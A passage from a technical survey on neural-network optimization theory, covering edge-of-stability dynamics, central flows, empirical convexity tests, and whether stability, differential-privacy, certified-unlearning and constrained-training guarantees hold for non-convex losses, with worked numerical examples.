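A slightly smaller step size doesn't help, because the sharpness then rises to the new stability threshold. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at 300. So a developer can't measure the sharpness in one run, choose a step size just below the limit it implies, and expect the next run to be stable.

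Sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. This fits the theory of lazy training, in which the curvature hardly changes. With SGD, sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, although larger steps and smaller batches still keep it lower. For this reason, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) uses a different measure, batch sharpness, which accounts for the direction of the sampled updates.

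### How an unstable run can still converge

We can follow this step by step in the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², whose sharpness at a minimum is a² + b². With η = 0.5 the threshold is 4, so the minimum at (1, 1), with a sharpness of 2, is stable, but the minimum at (2, ½), with a sharpness of 4.25, is unstable.

Suppose training starts at (2, 0.55), where the loss is 0.005. Continuous-time gradient descent would keep a² − b² fixed and end at a minimum with a sharpness of about 4.2. Gradient descent with η = 0.5 can't settle there. The product ab jumps from one side of 1 to the other, and by the eleventh step the loss has risen to about 0.020. But each step also shrinks a² − b², and larger swings shrink it faster. At any minimum,

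a² + b² = √((a² − b²)² + 4)

so as the difference shrinks, the nearby minima become flatter. Once their sharpness is below 4, the swings die out. The run converges to a minimum with a sharpness of about 3.8.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe a similar effect for general losses. Suppose the parameters swing around an average position θ̄ along the sharpest direction u, so that θ = θ̄ + xu. If S is the sharpness, the gradient is approximately

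∇L(θ) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xS(θ̄)u + ½x²∇S(θ̄)

The second term causes the swings, and it averages to zero because x does. The third term doesn't average out, because x² is never negative, and a step against it reduces the sharpness. It comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which the descent lemma doesn't use. Averaged over the swings, the parameters therefore follow

dθ/dt = −η(∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ))

where σ² is the average of x². While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and this is ordinary continuous-time gradient descent. At the threshold, Cohen, Damian and colleagues give σ² the one value that stops the sharpness from rising further:

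σ² = −2∇S·∇L/‖∇S‖²

They call the resulting path the central flow. A more general version covers the case where several eigenvalues are at the threshold at once, and another covers RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum.

In tests on six architectures, including a ResNet, a vision transformer and the sequence model Mamba, the flow generally stayed close to the real parameters, and much closer than continuous-time gradient descent did. It also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings. The loss along the flow falls steadily even when the actual loss jumps up and down.

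The derivation is not a proof, doesn't explain why the sharpness rises, and covers only full-batch training without momentum. Calculating the flow takes so much computation that the experiments used small networks. The predictions get worse with ReLU activations, cross-entropy and larger step sizes. At very large step sizes, real training sometimes diverges but the flow never does, so the approximation can miss the failures that a guarantee would have to exclude. Even if gradient descent followed the flow exactly, the loss might not reach L*. When one eigenvalue is at the threshold, the flow stops wherever ∇L points directly against ∇S, and the loss there can be well above the minimum.

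In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) looks for conditions under which the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent. Berthier writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a steep valley, h is a gentle slope along its floor, and ε is small. The swings then take about one step, the rise and fall of the sharpness takes about 1/√ε steps, and progress along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, that is 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε shrinks, the path approaches the central flow, provided it stays in the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Berthier calls this a conjecture with strong supporting evidence, because the method doesn't bound the error, and some artificial examples violate the sharpness condition.

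*Edge Flow* (2026) offers an alternative that tracks how the size of the swings changes over time. Unlike the central flow, it reproduces the sharpness's initial overshoot of 2/η.

### Proofs for large step sizes

Researchers have proved results for simpler cases. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function that behaves this way and proved why training on it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. *Product-Stability* (2026) covers losses that depend only on the product of two parameters, as in the two-weight network. It proves that gradient descent can converge even when it starts where the sharpness is above 2/η, if the loss satisfies a condition at its minimum, as binary cross-entropy does.

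For more general losses, *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proves that the curvature must reach 2/η. The theorem requires a loss with continuous second derivatives, which rules out ReLU. It doesn't predict how long the curvature stays near 2/η or how the loss falls during that time.

The guarantees closest to ordinary training are for classifiers with one hidden layer. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) proves that SGD converges at any step size and from any starting point. The best parameters visited improve at a rate of about 1/T, even while the loss goes up and down. Cross-entropy helps because its curvature, unlike that of squared error, fades as the classifier becomes more confident, so a step size that is too large at first can become stable later.

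*SGD with Large Learning Rates* (November 2026) improved the convergence rates for the stable phase of training. Its result requires a smooth, nearly homogeneous activation function, meaning that scaling the input roughly scales the output. The function's slope must also never vanish, so that no neuron stops learning. ReLU fails this last condition. Without special conditions, very large steps can prevent convergence. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work that documents cycles and chaos, and results showing that gradient descent then cannot converge from every starting point.

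It is also unclear how much instability is desirable. Wang and Roberts (2024) argue in *Can Stability be Detrimental?* that instability helps networks perform well on new data by moving them to flatter regions. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) designed methods that keep the product of step size and sharpness above 2 throughout training. They found that reaching very flat regions too early can slow convergence and make the network perform worse on new data.

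### Curvature in language models

Most of these measurements come from small image classifiers. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 language-model runs. The models had 43 million to 787 million parameters, and most were trained with AdamW.

The Hessian had negative eigenvalues throughout pretraining, so the loss was not convex even near the current parameters. After the initial warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one (with both adjusted for AdamW's rescaling). This small departure from convexity matters for theory based on quadratic approximations, because a quadratic with even one negative eigenvalue has no minimum, and gradient descent on it diverges at every step size from almost every starting point.

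To test the learning rate separately, Cai and colleagues took the quadratic approximation at a checkpoint and added just enough upward curvature to cancel the negative eigenvalues. They then simulated training on it at several learning rates. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Many checkpoints, though not all, were similarly close to the threshold of instability. This was less common with batches of 256 than with 512 or 1,024, and it disappeared after large enough cuts in the learning rate, so the end of a run may be stable even if the middle is not.

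A learning rate can also be too high. In runs with a peak learning rate of 0.04, the actual rate was on average about ten times the estimated threshold. These runs didn't diverge, but they ended with a higher loss.

### Checking the inequalities directly

A global assumption may fail without invalidating the proof that uses it. Proofs for convex losses usually add up the tangent inequality over all the steps, so they only need the total to hold. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, an earlier version of *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning*, measured this total in real runs. They calculated the convexity ratio

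Σ ∇L(θ_t)·(θ_t − θ_end) / Σ (L(θ_t) − L(θ_end))

where θ_end is the final parameter setting of an earlier run. For a convex loss, the ratio is at least 1. If it is some smaller positive number K, the usual proof still works, but its bound is 1/K times larger. At the point (0.1, −0.1) in the two-weight network, for example, the ratio for a single step is about 0.04, so the bound would be 25 times larger. If the ratio is negative, the downhill direction on balance points away from θ_end, and the proof fails.

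They also tested whether the tangent inequality held on average between consecutive steps. The table shows both results for runs with AdamW and with SGD plus momentum.

| Model and data | Convexity ratio | From one step to the next |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Above 0.5 | Consistent with convexity |
| BERT on web text | Between 0.1 and 1 | Mixed |
| GPT-2 on the Pile, a text collection | Negative | Consistent with convexity |
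| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Negative | Not convex |

So the convex proof might explain training on CIFAR-10, and on BERT with a bound up to ten times larger, but not on GPT-2 or ImageNet. GPT-2's loss looked convex over short distances but not over the whole run. Even the positive results are limited, because they use only one reference point and only the parameters the run visited.

The assumptions of non-convex theory also fit the measurements poorly. With tuned learning-rate schedules, the measured smoothness constant β was often between 1,000 and a million, which puts the classical step-size limit of 2/β between 0.002 and 0.000002. The constant also rose when the learning rate fell, as the sharpness does at the edge of stability.

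Tran and colleagues then checked whether the gradient after each step still pointed roughly the same way. They took the inner product of the parameter change and the new gradient, measured on fresh data. Most smoothness-based analyses imply that this product is negative on average, meaning that moving further in the same direction would still lower the loss. It was positive in almost every deep-learning run, which suggests that the optimiser was overshooting and bouncing between the walls of a narrow valley. The exception was GPT-2 on the Pile, but the product became positive when they shuffled the data or switched to another dataset.

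A positive product doesn't by itself contradict the descent lemma. On the loss ½Sθ², a step size between 1/S and 2/S makes θ jump past the minimum but land closer to it, so the product is positive even though the loss falls. But many proofs require a step size of at most 1/β and would not cover such a run.

One identity did hold in practice. If each update is multiplied by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average product exactly equals the average change in the loss, even if the loss is neither convex nor smooth. In Tran and colleagues' GPT-2 runs with this modification, the two totals matched closely. Some proofs about Goldstein points rely on this identity, so at least part of non-convex theory has a basis that measurements support.

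### When convex theory predicts the loss

Despite these failures, convex theory can accurately predict some features of training. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares the loss curves of language models trained with AdamW to a bound for SGD on convex losses, which don't need to be smooth. The bound applies to the final parameters and to any learning-rate schedule.

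For a constant learning rate, the best bound after T steps is

(DG/√T) × √(1 + H)

where D is the distance from the start to a reference point, G limits the size of the gradients, and H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/(T − 1), which grows like the logarithm of T. Lowering the learning rate steadily to zero at the end of the run removes the logarithm. For 50,000 steps, the constant schedule gives about 3.5DG/√T. Using the last fifth of the run for this cooldown gives about 2.7DG/√T, roughly a quarter less. The bound drops suddenly when the cooldown starts, and so do the losses of real language models. The theory also correctly predicts that the best learning rate is about twice as high for a cosine-shaped schedule as for a constant one with a cooldown.

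Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to choose learning rates in advance. They extended 50,000-step runs of models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, multiplying the learning rate by 0.525 for runs extended to 100,000 steps and by 0.375 for those extended to 200,000. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate, an improvement that would otherwise have needed about 6% or 7.25% more training.

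Another test started with the best learning rate for a 124-million-parameter model with a 20% cooldown and used the theory to predict the best one for a schedule that decreases throughout. The prediction, roughly double the original rate, was almost exactly right. The final loss was 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.

They have no explanation for why convex theory works so well here, but they suggest that the losses may be close enough to convex. GPT-2's convexity from one step to the next is consistent with this. They also found that the sudden drop in the bound is clearest when the gradient norms don't go to zero. So the convex theory matches best when training isn't approaching a stationary point, whereas most non-convex theorems guarantee that it does approach one.

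This record doesn't make the bound a guarantee for neural networks. The theorem holds for every convex loss, including untested ones, but for a non-convex loss the only support for the formula is that it worked on the models tested so far. It could fail on a new architecture or dataset, as the earlier convex bound failed on the two-weight network.

The theory also matches only the shape of the loss curve, not its height above the minimum. Schaipp and colleagues set D and G to 1 in most of their calculations because the real values are unknown, and their reference point can be any parameter setting, such as a nearby local minimum. A loss curve that levels off near 2.95 would match the theory equally well whether the network's lowest possible loss was 2.9 or 2.0. The shape is enough to choose a learning rate, where a wrong prediction wastes some computation, but not to establish the optimality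 gap.

### Limited budgets and single passes

Training runs for large language models also depart from the theorems' assumptions in their length and their use of data. Developers usually set a compute budget, then choose the model's size and the amount of data to minimize the loss within it. The loss is often still falling when the budget runs out, as it was for Manacá-1B. In Schaipp and colleagues' 100,000-step baseline, the loss was still dropping by 0.01 every 6,000 steps late in the constant phase. A theorem about the limit of infinite training doesn't apply to such a model. A finite-time theorem could, but only if its bound is useful after the number of steps the budget allows.

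Developers commonly train on most of the data only once. Each batch is then a fresh sample, so the SGD theorems apply directly to the expected loss on new data. Schaipp and colleagues note that the difference between training and test loss is negligible in this setting.

But training on a single pass through the data is a poor match for the theorems about reaching zero training loss, which allow gradient descent to revisit every example many times. One pass allows only one step of full-batch gradient descent, whereas Wang's theorem on transformers needed 20 billion passes in the earlier example. Large language models may also have too few parameters for these theorems. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, to predict 300 billion tokens, and the tangent kernel gives no positive PL constant when predictions outnumber parameters.

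### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system gives each answer a reward, and the update makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The training data therefore depend on the model's current parameters, whereas the usual SGD theorems assume samples from a fixed distribution.

If the prompts and the scoring system stay fixed, the expected reward is a fixed function of θ, and a theorem about stationary points can still apply to it if every update uses new answers from the current model. But developers often reuse answers from a slightly older version of the model, which can bias the gradient. If they change the scoring system during training, they also change the function the theorem is about.

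A small gradient is especially uninformative here. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and answers a question correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the loss is 1 − p and the size of the gradient is p(1 − p). If the model is right one time in a million, the gradient is about 0.000001, far below the tolerance of 0.01 in the earlier examples, but the loss is close to its maximum of 1. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update, so the model needs a million attempts on average before it learns anything.

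The success of this stage can therefore depend on how often the pretrained model already gives good answers, which a bound on the pretraining loss doesn't establish. The bound also stops applying once reinforcement learning changes the model's weights.

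## Which certificates fail when the loss is not convex?

Some certificates bound how much the trained model can depend on any one training example, rather than the optimality gap. A developer might want such a bound to show that the model will do as well on new data as in training, that it doesn't reveal anyone's data, or that it has forgotten a person who asked for removal. Many of the proofs still need convexity, because gradient descent on a convex loss keeps two runs close together when their datasets are nearly the same. Proving that training reaches zero loss doesn't help, because two runs that reach it can end at parameters that are far apart.

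### How far one example can move a run

When two runs of gradient descent on a one-parameter loss are at different points, one step multiplies the distance between them by |1 − ηh|, where η is the step size and h is the average curvature between the points. On a convex loss with smoothness constant β, h is between 0 and β, so the distance never grows if η is at most 2/β. Without convexity, h can be as low as −β, and a step can multiply the distance by 1 + ηβ. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) shows that the same limits hold with any number of parameters.

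With η = 0.01 and β = 10, the factor is 1.1 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on the distance grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹. Real runs separate far less, but a proof that uses only smoothness can't rule out growth this large.

The two-weight network shows a milder version of the problem. Two runs that start less than 0.003 apart, at (0.001, 0.001) and (−0.001, −0.001), are on opposite sides of the saddle's exceptional line and end about 2.8 apart, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both final networks compute the same function, so only someone who has the weights can tell them apart. Most proofs in this area, however, measure the distance between weights.

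In that network the starting point determines which side a run ends on, but on other losses a single training example can determine it. Suppose 999 of 1,000 examples each have the loss ¼(θ² − 1)², and the last has the loss θ. The run starts at a random θ between −0.0001 and 0.0001, where the slope from the other examples is almost zero, so the last example pushes θ down and the run ends near −1. If the last example's loss were −θ, the run would end near 1. On a convex loss, one example has much less influence. If the 999 examples had the loss ½θ² instead, changing the last one's loss from θ to −θ would move the end point only from −0.001 to 0.001.

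### Stability and performance on new data

A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any given example by only a small amount. Hardt and colleagues prove that the average difference between the training loss and the population risk is no larger than this amount. A safety argument can therefore use stability for its generalisation step, without counting the network's parameters.

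For convex losses the proof is short. Suppose no example's gradient is longer than G, and SGD uses one random example per step. With n examples, it picks the replaced one with probability 1/n, and that step can push the two runs apart by at most 2ηG. All the other steps leave them no further apart than before. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n, so the loss on any example changes by at most

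2ηG²T/n

For ten passes through 50,000 examples with η = 0.01 and G = 1, the stability bound is 0.2. Training longer improves the guarantee on the training loss but makes the stability bound larger and therefore weaker. If the loss is strongly convex, the stability bound stops growing as training continues.

Without convexity, the steps that use shared examples can also push the runs apart. With the same figures and β = 10, the bound would exceed 1 after about 130 steps, which makes it useless for a loss that is always between 0 and 1. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the step size at step t to be at most c/t. SGD usually takes many steps before it first uses the replaced example, and by then the step sizes are small. If this happens at step t₀, the distance can later grow by a factor of about (T/t₀)^(βc), which is polynomial in T instead of exponential. The resulting stability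 bound is

(1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) × (2cG²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1))

With β = 10 and c = 0.1, this is about 0.013 after the same ten passes. The convex bound for the same step sizes would be about 0.00005.

These step sizes soon become much smaller than the ones developers use, and the last one is 0.0000002. Keeping βc at 1 also requires smaller steps as β grows. At β = 1,000, the low end of what Tran and colleagues often measured, c must be 0.001, and the step sizes over the whole run add up to about 0.014. Since no gradient is longer than 1, the weights can't move further than that in total, so the certificate is valid but covers a network that has hardly trained.

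Weight decay of strength μ helps only a little, reducing the expansion factor from 1 + ηβ to 1 + η(β − μ). Removing the expansion completely would require μ ≥ β, which would make the loss convex.

### Privacy from clipping and noise

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a randomised training procedure. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. For every set S of possible trained models, the procedure must satisfy

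P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

Here ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for that limit to fail. If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the person's data as without it. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000.

The standard method is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the sum at every step. One example can then change the sum by only a limited amount, and the noise hides the change. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) points out that this works for any loss function. The protection doesn't depend on the parameter values or on whether the run converges. To get a guarantee for the whole run, the developer adds up the privacy loss from each step. The total ε grows roughly as √T, where T is the number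 of steps, so a run 100 times as long has an ε about ten times as large.

This accounting does not rely on convexity, but it pessimistically assumes that an attacker sees the parameters after every step, whereas developers usually release only the final ones. When researchers attack the final models of ordinary networks, they often extract less information than the accounting allows. If a proof could take into account that the intermediate parameters are hidden, developers could add less noise and get more accurate models.

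### Releasing only the final model

For convex losses, such a proof exists. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study noisy SGD that moves the parameters back into a region of diameter D whenever they leave it. If the loss is smooth and convex, they prove that ε is at most a constant times

(G/(nσ)) × √(min(T, Dn/(Gη)) × log(1/δ))

where σ is the size of the noise. After about Dn/(Gη) steps, further training costs no more privacy.

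The proof uses only the last part of the run. Two runs on neighbouring datasets can't be more than D apart when this part begins, because both are inside the region. Each later step adds fresh noise that makes the runs harder to tell apart, and convexity ensures that the gradient steps don't move them further apart. With D = 10, n = 50,000, G = 1 and η = 0.01, the privacy loss stops growing after about 50 million steps, so the improvement matters only for very long runs. The threshold is much lower for strongly convex loss functions.

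Altschuler and Talwar wrote that convexity "appears to be essential" for a bound on privacy loss that stops growing as training continues. Their argument fails near the boundary between regions that lead to two different minima, because a gradient step there pushes runs apart. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) later gave such a bound for a non-convex variant of the algorithm, but with full batches it is no better than the bound for adding noise once to the final model.

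Annamalai showed that releasing only the final parameter, and not the intermediate ones, does not improve the privacy guarantee for every loss. The counterexample has a single parameter and two datasets, one with ten billion zeros and the other with an extra 1. At each step, the gradient of an artificial loss function measures how strongly the latest noisy value suggests that the 1 is present. The update adds this evidence to a running total stored in the parameter's higher digits, where the noise is too small to disturb it. The gradient is split across billions of examples, so each example's share is small enough to avoid clipping. The final parameter therefore reveals as much as the whole sequence would. Annamalai ran the algorithm 5,000 times on each dataset, and the measured leakage matched the bound for releasing every step at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10.

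Ordinary networks don't have losses like this, and Annamalai leaves open whether a better bound holds for them. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) finds that hiding the intermediate steps gives no privacy benefit when the batch is large relative to the noise, but may help when the batch is small. Even then, an example's privacy loss doesn't fade to zero as training continues, whereas with convex losses it does.

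Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, prove that the privacy cost does stop growing without convexity, if the gradient changes continuously enough and the parameters stay in a bounded region. For smooth losses, the cost of hiding a distance D with the noise from the last k steps is proportional to

D² / (c⁻² + c⁻⁴ + … + c^(−2k))

where c is the expansion factor, 1 + ηβ. For a convex loss c is 1, so the denominator is k and every extra step helps. With c = 1.1, the denominator never exceeds 4.8. A thousand noisy steps then hide no more than about five would on a convex loss.

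The privacy loss therefore levels off later and at a higher value. With full batches, β = 10 and the other figures as before, the formula improves on step-by-step accounting only after about 10¹⁴ steps, compared with about 50 million for a convex loss. In a run at the edge of stability, ηβ would be at least 2 and the denominator at most ⅛, so the formula would never improve on the better of the two older methods, step-by-step accounting and adding noise once at the end.

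Chien and Li also have a version of their result for losses that aren't smooth. It requires the gradient to change by at most a constant times some power of the distance moved, with an exponent between 0 and 1. Annamalai's loss violates this condition because it rounds the parameter, which makes the gradient jump, so the two results are consistent. ReLU networks violate it too, because their gradients jump at the kinks. Chien and Li don't claim that neural networks satisfy the condition in general, and they acknowledge that treating all the weights as one long vector makes the constants large.

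### Removing data from a convex model

Certified unlearning requires the model after a removal and a model retrained without the removed data to satisfy the privacy inequality in both directions, so that nobody can reliably tell which one they have. Retraining always meets this requirement but can take a lot of compute.

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives a much faster method for linear models with a strongly convex loss. The method starts from the minimum and takes one Newton step, which uses the Hessian to jump to the minimum of a local quadratic approximation. For example, if the model is a single number θ, the data are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss for each value x is ½(θ − x)², training ends at the mean, 3. To remove the 6, the method divides the gradient of its loss at that point, −3, by the second derivative of the remaining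 loss, 3, and adds the result to θ. This gives 2, exactly the mean of the remaining values.

For logistic regression, the step lands close to, but not at, the new minimum. Even a tiny error can reveal the removed data, for example if a weight would have been exactly zero without that data. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the loss before training, which hides errors up to a fixed total. Each removal uses up part of that total, and when none is left the developer has to retrain.

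Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of scenes, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Supporting more than 10,000 removals reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, and each removal was more than 250 times faster than retraining. The model used features from a deep network trained on other, public images, so nothing had to be removed from that network. They describe removal as "unsupported" for models with non-convex losses.

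In the example with 1,000 training examples, training on all of them ends near −1. If someone removes the last example and takes a Newton step, θ moves to the nearest minimum of the remaining loss, which is at −1. But if they retrain without that example from a new random start, θ ends at 1 half the time. The removed example determined which minimum training reached, and a local correction can't reverse that. The inequality then requires δ to be at least ½, because retraining produces a positive θ with probability ½ and the Newton step never does.

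### Removing data from a network

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt the Newton step to non-convex losses. They add a number λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so that all of them are positive, and keep the weights inside a ball of radius C. Their basic theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum in the ball, both before and after the removal. The distance between the updated model and the retrained one is then at most

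2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min)

where M limits how fast the Hessian changes and λ_min is its smallest eigenvalue before the addition. Noise in proportion to this bound gives the certificate.

If the loss curves downwards in any direction, λ_min is negative and the bound is greater than 2C, but two points in a ball of radius C can't be more than 2C apart. So a developer could skip the Newton step, add noise to the original model, and get a certificate at least as strong. Guo and colleagues used convexity to prove that the step itself removes most of the example's influence. Without convexity, the certificate relies on the noise to hide all of that influence.

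Zhang and colleagues' measurements support this. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0 to 10,000 reduced the bound from about 35,000 to 43.8. The actual distance to the retrained model stayed at about 26 throughout, even though a large λ makes the Newton step very small, so the step apparently did little to reduce that distance.

With a bound of 43.8, δ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the standard formula adds noise with a standard deviation of about 98 to every weight, which would destroy the network. In one test of how the noise affects performance, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1,000, at which the inequality allows an outcome to be 10⁴³⁴ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. They also treated the smoothness constants as adjustable settings, because finding real upper bounds can be intractable. They acknowledge that this makes the stated certification level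 imprecise.

The unlearned models performed well. F1 scores on test data fell from 97.5 to 97.4 for a small network on handwritten digits and from 93.3 to 92.9 for ResNet-18 on house numbers, and stayed at 83.0 on CIFAR-10. The method was also more than ten times faster than retraining. But these results describe particular models and don't strengthen the certificate. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) also relaxes its guarantee for networks, from ε = 1 and δ = 0.001 for logistic regression to ε = 100 and δ = 0.1 for a convolutional network.

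Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, avoid the Hessian. Their method returns to a checkpoint saved K steps before the end of training, runs K steps of gradient descent on the remaining data, and adds noise. The original and retrained runs start from the same point, so early checkpoints are close together. To remove m of n examples after T steps of training, the noise needs a standard deviation of

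2mG × h(K) × √(2 log(1.25/δ)) / (βnε)

When m is small compared with n, h(K) is approximately (1 + ηβ)^T − (1 + ηβ)^K, so the amount of noise depends directly on the expansion factor. Suppose a developer removes one of 50,000 examples after 1,000 steps, with η = 0.01, β = 10, G = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Rewinding halfway requires noise of about 5 × 10³⁶ per weight. Rewinding 999 steps still requires about 4 × 10³⁵, and only a full retrain reduces the noise to zero. If the loss were convex, the expansion factor would be 1 and, by the same argument, the halfway rewind would require noise of only about 0.001.

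Mu and Klabjan also analyse losses that satisfy the PL inequality. They get better guarantees on the unlearned model's loss, but the formula for the noise doesn't change. The PL inequality ensures that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, but it may reach a different one after a removal.

Their main comparison used a fixed noise level of 0.01 instead of the level from the theorem. They removed all the data from selected people, which made up between 1% and 2% of the dataset. For a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of 100 celebrities, the test score fell from 0.984 to between 0.948 and 0.953, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a small network trained on hospital records, it stayed at about 0.73. When they calculated the noise from the theorem, they estimated β and G by sampling, which can miss the largest values. They also trained with large mini-batches, but the theorem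 covers only full-batch gradient descent.

Testing the unlearned models with attacks can't replace the missing guarantee. One attack compares a model's outputs before and after the removal to identify the removed people's photographs. It scored between 0.68 and 0.77 against the rewound models, but 0.81 against a model retrained from scratch without those photographs. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model retains information about the removed data, and a low score shows only that this attack failed.

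Mu and Klabjan didn't test an earlier method that adds noise throughout training, because its developers had described its bound for non-convex losses as "not tight enough to be applied in practice". That bound, too, depends exponentially on several settings.

### Letting the noise do the work

These methods use the smoothness constant β to decide how much noise to add, so underestimating β invalidates the certificate. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) argues that this effectively excludes modern networks, because their smoothness constants are hard to compute. Its own method fine-tunes the model with clipping and noise, and the clipping provides the bound that would otherwise require smoothness. One version takes ln(1.25/δ) steps, or about 12 for δ = 0.00001, though each step may need more noise when the learning rate is small. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, describes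 noisy fine-tuning as a way to avoid restrictive smoothness assumptions and make certificates more applicable to large non-convex models.

Differential privacy can also serve as an unlearning certificate. If a model depends only slightly on each person's data, it is already close in distribution to a model trained without any one person, and the developer can honour a removal request without changing the model. Like DP-SGD's privacy guarantee, this certificate does not require a convex loss, but the added noise can reduce accuracy, especially if it has to cover many removals. Guo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on house numbers this way, with enough noise to cover ten removals. At ε of about 0.1, its accuracy was 22.7%. They raised accuracy to 71.2% by using private training only for the feature extractor and the convex removal method for a linear layer on top.

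The table sorts the certificates by whether they fail without convexity, survive at a price, or never needed it.

| Certificate | With a convex loss | Without convexity |
|---|---|---|
| Newton-step removal with a small amount of noise | Valid at the exact minimum of a strongly convex loss | Fails, because retraining may reach a different minimum |
| Final-model privacy bound for every loss of the given type | Valid for smooth losses in a bounded region | Fails, because of Annamalai's counterexample |
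| Final-model privacy bound for smooth losses in a bounded region | Levels off after about Dn/(Gη) steps | Survives, but levels off later and at a higher privacy loss |
| Stability bound for SGD | Valid for constant step sizes up to 2/β | Survives if step sizes shrink like 1/t |
| Newton-step removal inside a ball | Noise can be small if the loss is strongly convex | Survives, with enough noise to hide any difference within the ball |
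| Rewinding to a checkpoint | Noise grows in proportion to the steps before the checkpoint | Survives, but noise can grow exponentially with the length of training |
| Step-by-step privacy accounting for DP-SGD | Valid | Never needed convexity |
| Unlearning by clipped, noisy fine-tuning | Valid | Never needed convexity |

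## Can a safety guarantee rest on training having converged?

A developer can also build a safety requirement into the training objective and argue that the model is safe because training met that requirement. In constrained training, the objective includes a limit on some measured harm. In a safety case based on debate, the objective is to win a game that is supposed to reward honesty. Both arguments hold only if training gets close to a global optimum, which nobody can yet show for a large network.

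### Training with a limit on harm

H(θ) is a model's average harm, and c is the most the developer will accept. This harm could be the error rate for one group of people, or the loss on images that an attacker has altered. The aim is to minimise the loss L(θ) subject to H(θ) ≤ c.

Developers often minimise L + λH instead, with a fixed weight λ. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, object that choosing λ takes trial and error, and that sometimes no choice gives an acceptable model. Standard generalisation theory also covers only the sum, so it doesn't show that H will stay below c on new data. They let λ, now called a multiplier, change during training, and work with the Lagrangian

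L(θ) + λ(H(θ) − c)

The dual function d(λ) is the minimum of this expression over θ. It can't exceed the loss of any model that meets the limit, because the second term is zero or negative for such a model. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest loss within the limit and the largest value of d.

Suppose the limit on harm is 0.1 and only two models are available. Model A has a loss of 0.1 and a harm of 0.2, and model B has a loss of 0.3 and a harm of 0. Only B meets the limit, so the lowest allowed loss is 0.3. The dual function is the smaller of 0.1 + 0.1λ and 0.3 − 0.1λ. It is largest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.2, so the duality gap is 0.1.

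Suppose the class also contains a model that copies A on half the inputs and B on the other half. If both halves are representative, its loss is 0.2 and its harm is 0.1, so it meets the limit and closes the gap. This is why the gap can vanish for a rich class of models even when the losses aren't convex. Chamon and colleagues assume that no single input has positive probability, so the inputs can be split in any proportion, and that the class contains every such combination. The achievable pairs of loss and harm then form a convex region. If the losses are convex functions of the model's output, as cross-entropy is, averaging the models' outputs has a similar effect without the condition on the inputs.

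A finite network can only approximate these combinations. If its average error in doing so is at most ν, the best allowed loss and the dual optimum calculated from training data differ by at most

(1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ)

where M limits how fast the losses change with the output, ζ is the sampling error, and Δ limits the size of the multipliers. With M = 1, ν = ζ = 0.01 and Δ = 1, this is 0.04. But Δ can be large when the limit is hard to meet. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and the best available margin below the limit is 0.02, the theorem ensures only that Δ is at most 50. The bound is then 1.02, which is useless.

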